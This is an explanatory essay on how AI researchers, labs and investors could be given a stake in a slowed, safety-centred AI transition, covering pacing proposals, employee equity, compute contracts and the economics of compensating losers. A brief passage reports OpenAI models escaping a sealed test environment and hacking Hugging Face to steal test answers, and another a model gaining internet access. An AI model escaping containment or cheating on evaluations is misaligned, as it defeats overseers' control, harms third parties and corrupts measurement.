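# Giving AI capabilities researchers and labs a stake in a safety-centered transition

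## The AI labs, their researchers and the proposals to slow down

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field at the end of 2026, with Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies behind them. Over the summer and autumn of 2026, many people at these companies, including some chief executives, said publicly that AI may have to advance more slowly, even though they earn their living from its fast progress.

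A safety-centered transition is a change after which frontier development goes only as fast as safety work can justify. The incumbents, meaning the researchers, companies and investors whose income, wealth or standing depends on the present course, would probably lose something and are likely to resist. One response is to give them a stake in the change, which is an interest that gains value if the transition succeeds and loses value if it fails. Whether that could work depends first on who these people are and what kind of slowdown is proposed.

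### What the labs do, and how few people do it

Building a model takes two main steps. In pretraining, a program runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts the text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a piece of software, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. The lab then runs the finished model for its customers, which engineers call inference. Much of the safety problem arises because nobody writes the model's behavior by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute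 (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. A capabilities researcher might look for a change to the training method that achieves the same performance with half the chips. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, which researchers call alignment, and to detect and limit harm when they don't. A safety researcher might build a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating.

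Safety research and capabilities research overlap. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and also easier to sell. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so alignment researchers could learn little from them. He thinks today's models are what safety researchers need to study. If he is right, safety research depends partly on the models that capabilities research produces.

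Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They added up the published contributor lists for six models, which ranged from 1,135 names for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They then roughly doubled that figure to cover companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish no comparable list. They also say that a much smaller group, likely in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. Their evidence for this is thin, consisting of common belief in the field and a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. These estimates are a year old, and the labs have probably hired many more people since.

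Still, the order of magnitude matters more than the exact count. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the main companies that make AI hardware. If only a few thousand people's cooperation matters, it is at least conceivable to pay them, move them to other work or persuade them one at a time.

### Why the labs race

Racing means developing AI faster than one would without competitors, for fear that a rival gets there first. A lab that slows down by itself loses customers, investors and recruits to labs that don't, and the frontier keeps advancing anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Countries face the same problem. The MIRI team estimates that if only the United States paused,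 the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

Labs have reasons besides money to stay in the race. Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that if a company near the frontier is careful, recruits and customers will reward it and rivals will copy its practices. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for restraint is winning the commercial race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. How sincere the theory is hardly matters for incentives. A lab that believes it is the safest has another reason not to fall behind.

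Two things changed the mood in 2026. AI systems began to do a large share of the work of building AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement once each generation helps build the next. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and called for a global mechanism that could slow or pause development. But the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

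In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

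### Three forms a slowdown could take

Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development, by agreement or by law. In the mildest version, the companies do it themselves. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He says explicitly that he does not mean halting training. Every lab would give evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic has committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

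The November essay turns part of this into an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. It also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

Even a voluntary slowdown needs help from governments, because competitors who agree to hold back may violate antitrust law. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, though agreement with rivals looked hard to reach. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Under such an arrangement, a lab would lose weeks or months and might fall behind its rivals, but it would keep its products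 and customers, and most of its researchers would continue their current work.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2027* ended in catastrophe, goes much further and recommends a verified slowdown. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents the recommendation as a story. The American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) from 2030 to 2040, and each can check that the other is complying. Companies in several countries keep scaling up, slowly and openly, "instead of racing each other in secrecy," according to the plan as quoted in Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's writers, told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except the model weights.

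Plan A would hold back improvements in algorithms and let most progress come from additional computing power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan still lets researchers share discoveries, so somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would rather make it a crime to spread such knowledge, or close the labs altogether. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks, but was open to the harsher approach if it gained political support. What capabilities researchers would lose depends on which approach is adopted. The commenter's would end their occupation. Under Plan A they would keep jobs in AI, with less secrecy and a much slower pace, and those who are best at finding better algorithms would notice the change most.

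The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its limits on training runs are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Existing models could stay in service.

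The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, a level nobody would be monitoring. The drafters conclude that a limit on computing power alone would not be enough and that the research has to stop too. They acknowledge that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" and that technical experts may lose their jobs. As a precedent for supporting those experts, they mention the program that kept Soviet weapons scientists employed.

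### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the frontier AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

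The signers deliberately asked for the option to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter downplayed the danger. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays Soares's criticism at length but thinks the letter had to be vague for so many senior people to sign it.

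They did sign. The list includes Amodei and several of his co-founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The total stood at 1,224 the day after publication and had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison. An early count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi reproduces, sets the signers at the three largest labs against the staff totals on LinkedIn:

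| Employer | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough because the staff totals cover everyone from sales to facilities and the Google signers include people who work outside DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from the first day, which has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The job titles range from account executive and recruiter to the lead of OpenAI's pretraining systems. The signers therefore included people outside safety, some of whom do the work that a slowdown would slow. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, "I used to wish it was easier to find big training wins," and now half wishes it were harder.

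The signers have different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that the labs must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive, while a colleague who signed the same text opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. They agree that any measure should apply to every lab at once. Signers give up very little by signing on those terms, particularly when their employer has endorsed the text. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders are worried and would not fight the preparations, but they don't show how many would accept a smaller fortune or a different job.

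### The pauses so far

Companies have also briefly slowed down on their own. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities, the top tier of its own risk scale, and paused some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A wider pause followed on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra.

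Accounts of the extent of OpenAI's slowdown differ. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety, whereas *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) describes a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

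The next decision was also ad hoc. A research model gained limited access to the internet on September 20, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the safeguards the company has added since, including a rule that frontier models be trained without a live internet connection.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related projects. That would be about 2% of the staff that LinkedIn showed in July.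 For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the training delay in December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay itself. Such a small effect is plausible because rival labs keep working and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

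Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the labs to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The people involved gave up little in these pauses. The labs kept their customers, and the best-documented loss is a few weeks of schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons in a single morning, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. People would have much more to lose from a verified ten-year slowdown or a halt lasting decades. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations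 about AI. Many lab employees hold shares in their employers, and the companies have contracted for computing power years ahead. Who would bear the losses from a slowdown large enough to matter, and what could lead them to support it?

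## What researchers and labs have at stake now

### What counts as a stake

A person's stake in the transition is how much better off they end up if it lasts than if it collapses. Suppose a researcher owns shares worth $10 million, and a new law that slows every lab cuts their value to $4 million. If the law holds, her shares stay at $4 million. If it collapses and the race resumes, they recover to $10 million. Her stake is minus $6 million, so she has a reason to hope for the law's repeal.

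Compensating her for her loss whether or not the transition succeeds still leaves her with a financial reason to want it to fail. If the government pays her $6 million on the day the law takes effect, she ends up with $10 million if the law holds and $16 million if it collapses. She no longer has a financial reason to fight the law before it passes, but afterwards she would still gain $6 million if it collapsed. Yearly payments that stop if the race resumes would give her a reason to want the law to hold. With $1 million a year for ten years, she ends up with $14 million if the law holds and $12 million if it collapses after two years.

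Severance pay, retraining and bribes are not stakes in the transition. Severance pay rewards someone for leaving, and the sum is the same whatever the AI companies do next. Retraining gives people a skill whose value depends on who is hiring. A bribe buys a single act, such as a vote or a signature, from someone who owes others their honest judgment, and once paid, that person has no further interest in the result.

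People can have a say in decisions without a financial stake, and vice versa. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing, describes a class of shares for employees that carries votes on certain limited matters but no right to any money. The company's business partners mostly hold another class, which has the same financial value as ordinary shares but no votes.

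Some arrangements can be either compensation or a stake, depending on their terms. A lump sum for staying idle is compensation, but yearly payments that stop when the slowdown ends give a researcher a stake in it, provided they exceed what the researcher would earn by returning to capabilities work. Shares in a lab that pauses alone lose value as customers leave for rivals, so their owners gain when the pause ends. If a rule binds every lab, the same shares may hold their value or rise, which would give their owners a stake in the rule.

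A guaranteed safety job gives a researcher a stake in the transition only if the job depends on it. A researcher whose contract promises her ten years of safety work whatever happens has less to fear from a slowdown, but no particular reason to defend it. If her job exists because the law requires labs to justify each new model, she would lose it if the law were repealed.

### What researchers hold

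Employees' shares are now worth far more than their salaries, at least at Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. At a hypothetical cash salary of $1 million a year, earning that much would take 44 years.

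About 1.77 billion of the underlying shares are held as options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Another 1.03 billion are restricted stock units, which the company promises to deliver as shares once conditions such as length of service are met. Staff must pay to use their options, but the average price is only $2.91, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). That cost reduces the total by about $5 billion, and taxes will reduce it by much more.

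Holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. Fore puts the second group at 400 or more. Nearly half the staff therefore have less than $10 million, and some of the total probably belongs to people who have already left. A new hire who quits loses her unvested shares, which she has not yet worked long enough to own outright, while an early employee can leave with most of her wealth.

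The value of these holdings also changes a great deal without any slowdown. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on their second, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). On paper, that one-day fall cost the staff about $23 billion, or an average of $4.4 million each.

Selling shares ends this exposure, because cash doesn't lose value when a lab slows down. Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. More than half of each holding stays locked up for longer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes an earlier chance to sell in February, before the price rose.

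Staff sold less in that round than investors wanted to buy, perhaps because some expected to do better after the listing, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI is not yet listed, but it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees this summer. Its staff had sold $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reports that staff across the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June. Many senior people could therefore lose their remaining shares and still be rich, although each new share grant ties them to the company again.

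Researchers also stand to lose things that money doesn't easily replace, most obviously computing power. A capabilities researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a university can no longer run the experiments that made her reputation, and few other employers could offer her the same equipment. She leaves behind colleagues who understand the work, and she can't take unpublished results with her to show what she did. If her employer sponsors her visa, she may also lose the right to stay in the country.

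Some researchers are also motivated by a sense of mission. Fore notes that Anthropic has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Such people may accept a slowdown without compensation if they think it makes AI safer, but they may refuse one no matter how much money they are offered if they believe that faster AI will cure diseases sooner.

### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

The best-known case of lab employees using their power was their campaign to reinstate OpenAI's chief executive, which had nothing to do with a pause. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Sam Altman and said only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the board reinstated him and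 resigned. More than 700 had soon signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the firing as a board member. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone.

The employees had a large financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. It would probably go ahead if he returned, and it later did.

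But money can't be the whole explanation. More than nine in ten employees signed, so the list must have included recent hires with little or nothing to sell. Anyone who carried out the threat to leave would have given up the future growth of OpenAI's shares for a job at a much larger company. Many were loyal to Altman, the board had explained almost nothing, and after the first few hundred names, staying off the list took more courage than signing. The pending sale gave people a reason to want Altman back quickly, but many would have wanted that anyway because they were angry at the board. The episode is evidence of how fast staff can overturn a board's decision, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a safety pause, because nobody was asking them to slow down.

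Far more money is at stake now. OpenAI was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), more than 14 times as much as in the 2023 deal. Anthropic's staff also have a formal means of influence. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

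### Why staff incentives can deter a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a general argument from the revolt. It concerns a conditional pause, in which a lab stops developing more capable models because a danger that it named in advance has appeared. The argument has four steps:

1. A sudden pause is hardest on the people who train frontier models. Some lose their jobs, and others spend stressful months without a clear role.
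2. These people have influence. They tend to have the highest status in the company and long track records, so they can rally everyone else.
3. They can leave for a lab that hasn't paused, and take their skills and inside knowledge with them.
4. A lab that foresees this has a strong reason never to pause. If it pauses anyway, it loses people to less careful rivals, who then reach the dangerous stage sooner.

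The third step is easy to believe, since California, where most of the big American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. But it depends on employees having somewhere to go. A slowdown that bound every lab would remove most of the threat, so labs have another reason to insist on acting together. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not pace frontier development alone.

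The post suggests ways to address the stress and the lost roles. A lab could warn its staff when a pause looked likely within a year, perhaps using an internal prediction market in which employees bet on whether one will happen. It could keep an up-to-date plan for reorganizing itself so that fewer people had nothing to do during a pause. Unhappy employees could take paid leave, for several years if necessary. The post also recommends a culture that honors small personal sacrifices, and agreements between companies to pause together.

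Shares don't appear in the original argument. A commenter called this an "extremely major" omission and proposed paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value if capabilities work stops. Another suggested that labs buy back the shares they had already handed out. OpenAI's $7 billion purchase shows that a lab can do this on a large scale, though OpenAI did it to let staff raise cash before a possible listing, and staff were free to keep their shares. Paying in cash is also much harder than paying in shares for a company short of money. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* suggests a cheaper precaution, which is to have someone sit down with each new employee and explain that the company plans to pause one day and that "the value of your equity might tank."

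Paid leave, cash pay and buybacks all weaken a researcher's reasons to oppose a pause. They give her no reason to want the pause to last, unless the leave ends when the pause does and is better than going back to work.

The commenters disagreed about how hard it would be to find other work for everyone. One thought each employee should have a "pause role," a safety project they would join if the lab paused, but doubted that a large company could switch in days or weeks and said the right projects would depend on what had caused the pause. Another replied that software companies move people between very different teams all the time. This commenter thought that those who keep servers running or clean data would barely notice the change, and that the relatively few researchers probably have safety ideas they never had time for. A third expected the switch to be easy only in a lab that already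 devoted a large share of its staff to safety.

The harshest objections came from a commenter who thought voluntary pauses would fail whatever the staff received. A lab that pauses gives up its lead, the commenter argued, so spending its savings on idle researchers would be risky. The commenter also considered the talent shortage partly artificial, because no more than a few thousand people have ever had large numbers of chips to experiment with. If labs pay those people to stay out of the field, tens of thousands of others will learn to do the work. And AI that improves itself could let less careful labs buy computing power instead of hiring researchers.

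Governments might not cooperate either. The same commenter noted that tens of thousands of people worked eagerly during the Cold War on nuclear weapons that threatened their own countries. Another expected governments to nationalize the labs, forbid researchers to emigrate and push ahead with military uses. Someone else replied that the United States might prefer an enforceable pause with a slight lead to a race with a large lead.

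The objection that bought-out researchers would be replaced has become stronger since then, because AI now does much of the labs' own research. There is still a case for looking after the staff, but buying out a few hundred experts would delay the field only temporarily unless something also restricted their replacement. The pauses of 2026 are a weak test of the original argument. No revolt like the one in 2023 followed them, but they lasted weeks, employees kept their shares, and many had already signed "Pacing the Frontier."

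### What labs and investors hold

Anthropic's value has risen so fast that it is hard to say how much would be lost in a slowdown. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at about $350 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June. Fore values it at $1.5 trillion at the November listing. Cameron gives a lower figure of $1.27 trillion for the end of the first day, although the share price was higher by then, presumably because that figure counts fewer shares. If a slowdown wiped out two thirds of the $1.5 trillion, the company would still be worth more than in February, but investors who bought in November would lose heavily.

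Anthropic's largest outside owners are also its suppliers. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14%, according to Dina's *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026). Both rent it computing power, and Google also competes with it. Broadcom sells it equipment, offers loans to help it pay, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November, Zinner reports. If Anthropic slowed down, these companies could lose money as both shareholders and suppliers.

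Shareholders who plan to give their wealth away still have an interest in the share price. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which could come to more than $100 billion, and the causes they choose will receive more if the price stays high. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI held shares and rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so its board would have to weigh any slowdown against the effect on its own endowment.

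Long contracts for computing power make Anthropic even more dependent on growth. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that the company entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The company's own total, which covers all its purchase and lease obligations, was $900.9 billion in the filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

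Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's commitments. Anthropic could cover the gap for some time, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing and Zinner reports that the listing and a private sale added about $117 billion. But the commitments before the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion, and according to the filing, the company's ability to pay them depends on gaining customers and revenue. Its business plan also depends on AI that helps build better AI, which several pacing proposals would restrict.

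### The price of the people and the price of the machines

Suppose that a slowdown needs the cooperation of 500 key researchers and that each would lose $2 million in share value. Both numbers are invented. Compensating them fully would cost $1 billion, about 0.2% of the $517 billion. The holdings at Anthropic suggest that $2 million is much too low, so the table also shows larger losses, which are hypothetical too.

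| Who loses, and how much | Total | Share of $517 billion | Share of $900.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 researchers, $2 million each | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 500 researchers, $22 million each (half the average Anthropic holding) | $11 billion | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 500 researchers, $50 million each (half of a $100 million holding) | $25 billion | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| All Anthropic staff, half of their combined holdings | $116 billion | 22% | 13% |

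A slowdown would destroy less than the full sum of Anthropic's contracts, because Anthropic gets computing power for its money. It can use that power to serve existing customers or for safety research, or perhaps let someone else take it over. Much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion even if it leaves the machines idle, but pays only as they deliver the capacity. Another $213.8 billion may never fall due because it carries conditions or termination rights, according to *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026).

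Anthropic would lose the difference between what it pays for capacity and what that capacity is worth after a slowdown. If it could neither use nor resell a fifth of the $900.9 billion in capacity, again an invented share, it would lose about $180 billion. That is still about seven times the $25 billion needed to pay 500 researchers $50 million each.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to providing for a small group of researchers, even very rich ones. Choosing whom to include would be harder, because the people with the largest holdings joined early and aren't necessarily those whose work matters most today. The payments would also do nothing for the owners of the machines. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed" and will prevent the companies from slowing down. That is too strong as a general rule, since Anthropic's shares rose the morning after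 it announced its six-week delay. But a ten-year slowdown, unlike a six-week delay, would threaten the revenue needed to pay for contracts running to 2045.

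## Why people who lose from a reform can block it

Compensating everyone who would lose from a long slowdown might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the slowdown prevented a catastrophe, the public would gain far more than that. But reforms often fail even when the gains exceed the losses, because the winners seldom compensate the losers, who then oppose the reform.

### Compensation in theory and in fact

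Economists often judge a reform by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A reform passes if the people who gain from it could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off, even if they never pay anything. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper at the expense of landowners. According to the dictionary entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should be compensated was a political question, on which an economist "could hardly pronounce an opinion."

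Suppose, hypothetically, that a slowdown is worth $300 billion to the public and costs the incumbents $100 billion. It passes the test because the public could compensate the incumbents in full and still be $200 billion better off. Nobody ends up worse off if the public actually pays, but if it pays nothing, the incumbents lose $100 billion even though the slowdown passes the test.

Compensating the people who lose from a slowdown would be harder than compensating those who lose from cheap bread. People who spend less on bread have money left over that a government can tax. A slightly lower chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is valuable, but it gives people no extra money to tax. The government would have to find the money elsewhere while the slowdown reduced the profits it could tax.

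The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941. When a reform leaves society with more of one good and less of another, both the reform and its repeal can pass the test. A long slowdown would change what society produces, so whether its gains exceed its losses may depend on whether one starts from the world with the slowdown or the world without it.

### Few losers against many winners

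People who lose from a reform often find it easier to organize than people who gain from it. Mancur Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) restates an argument he first made in 1965. A farmer who would profit from a tariff has little reason to pay dues to the group that lobbies for it, because he gets the benefit whether or not he pays, and his dues almost certainly won't determine whether the tariff passes. If an industry has only two large firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be reason enough to lobby, while each member of a group of a million gets only a millionth.

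Suppose the $100 billion loss falls on five labs, at $20 billion each, and 300 million people share the $300 billion gain, at $1,000 each. If a lab spends $100 million on a campaign that makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass, it saves $200 million on average. A citizen who gives $100 to support the law would have to make it ten percentage points more likely to pass to break even.

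Large groups can organize if they reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. Olson calls these rewards and punishments selective incentives. Some unions make membership a condition of employment. Farm organizations deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay to farmers. Consumers and taxpayers have few such tools. There are enough AI researchers that each could leave the effort to others. But they work side by side, so social pressure can take the place of a formal incentive, as it probably did in the OpenAI revolt of 2023.

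But small groups don't always win. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that the outcome depends on how quickly the burden on each person grows as they lobby more. If doubling one's effort at least quadruples the burden, larger groups lobby more effectively whatever kind of benefit they seek, because many people can each do a little without much burden. If the burden grows more slowly, the larger group can still have the advantage, provided that enough of the benefit is public, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe is almost entirely public in this sense.

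Which theory fits AI better may depend on whether people contribute money or time. A lab can double its campaign spending by writing a larger check, and the second million dollars is no harder to give than the first. Volunteers have limited free time, so each extra hour is harder to give. Incumbents should therefore do best where money decides the outcome, and the public where votes do.

### A reform that fails although most people would gain

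Olson's scattered winners at least know that they would win. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, study what happens when many people don't know whether they would win or lose. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty are certain to gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 each and 40 will lose 1 each, but none of them knows in advance whether they will gain or lose. (These are the paper's numbers, multiplied by five.) If the reform passes, 60 people gain and 40 lose, for a net gain of 20.

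Each of the 60 uncertain voters has a 1/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 2/3 chance of losing 1. The average result is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so all 60 vote no and the reform fails by 60 to 40. The voters make no mistake and have no special dislike of risk, and they may even know that a majority would benefit.

The same uncertainty can make voters adopt a reform that most of them later regret. But once it is in force, people find out who has lost and can repeal it. If they reject a good reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favors the status quo over time.

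Insurance can keep the reform from being blocked. Suppose everyone who gains pays 2/3 into a fund, and everyone who loses receives 1 from it. The 60 winners pay in 40, which is what the 40 losers need.

| Voters | No insurance | Insurance | Winners cancel the insurance after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 certain winners | +1 | +1/3 | +1 |
| 20 who turn out to win | +1 | +1/3 | +1 |
| 40 who turn out to lose | −1 | 0 | −1 |
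| Average for the uncertain 60 | −1/3 | +1/9 | −1/3 |

With insurance, the 60 uncertain voters expect to gain 1/9 each, and the reform passes unanimously. After the vote, however, there are 60 winners and 40 losers, so the winners have a majority and could each save 2/3 by voting to end the payments. If the uncertain voters think there is more than one chance in four that this will happen, they expect to lose and vote no despite the promised insurance.

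This is a commitment problem, in which people doubt a promise because its maker will later have reason to break it. A government could avoid it by paying researchers in advance, but a lump sum gives them no stake in the slowdown, and yearly payments require them to trust future governments. One compromise is to put the whole sum at the start in an independent trust that pays them each year the slowdown holds.

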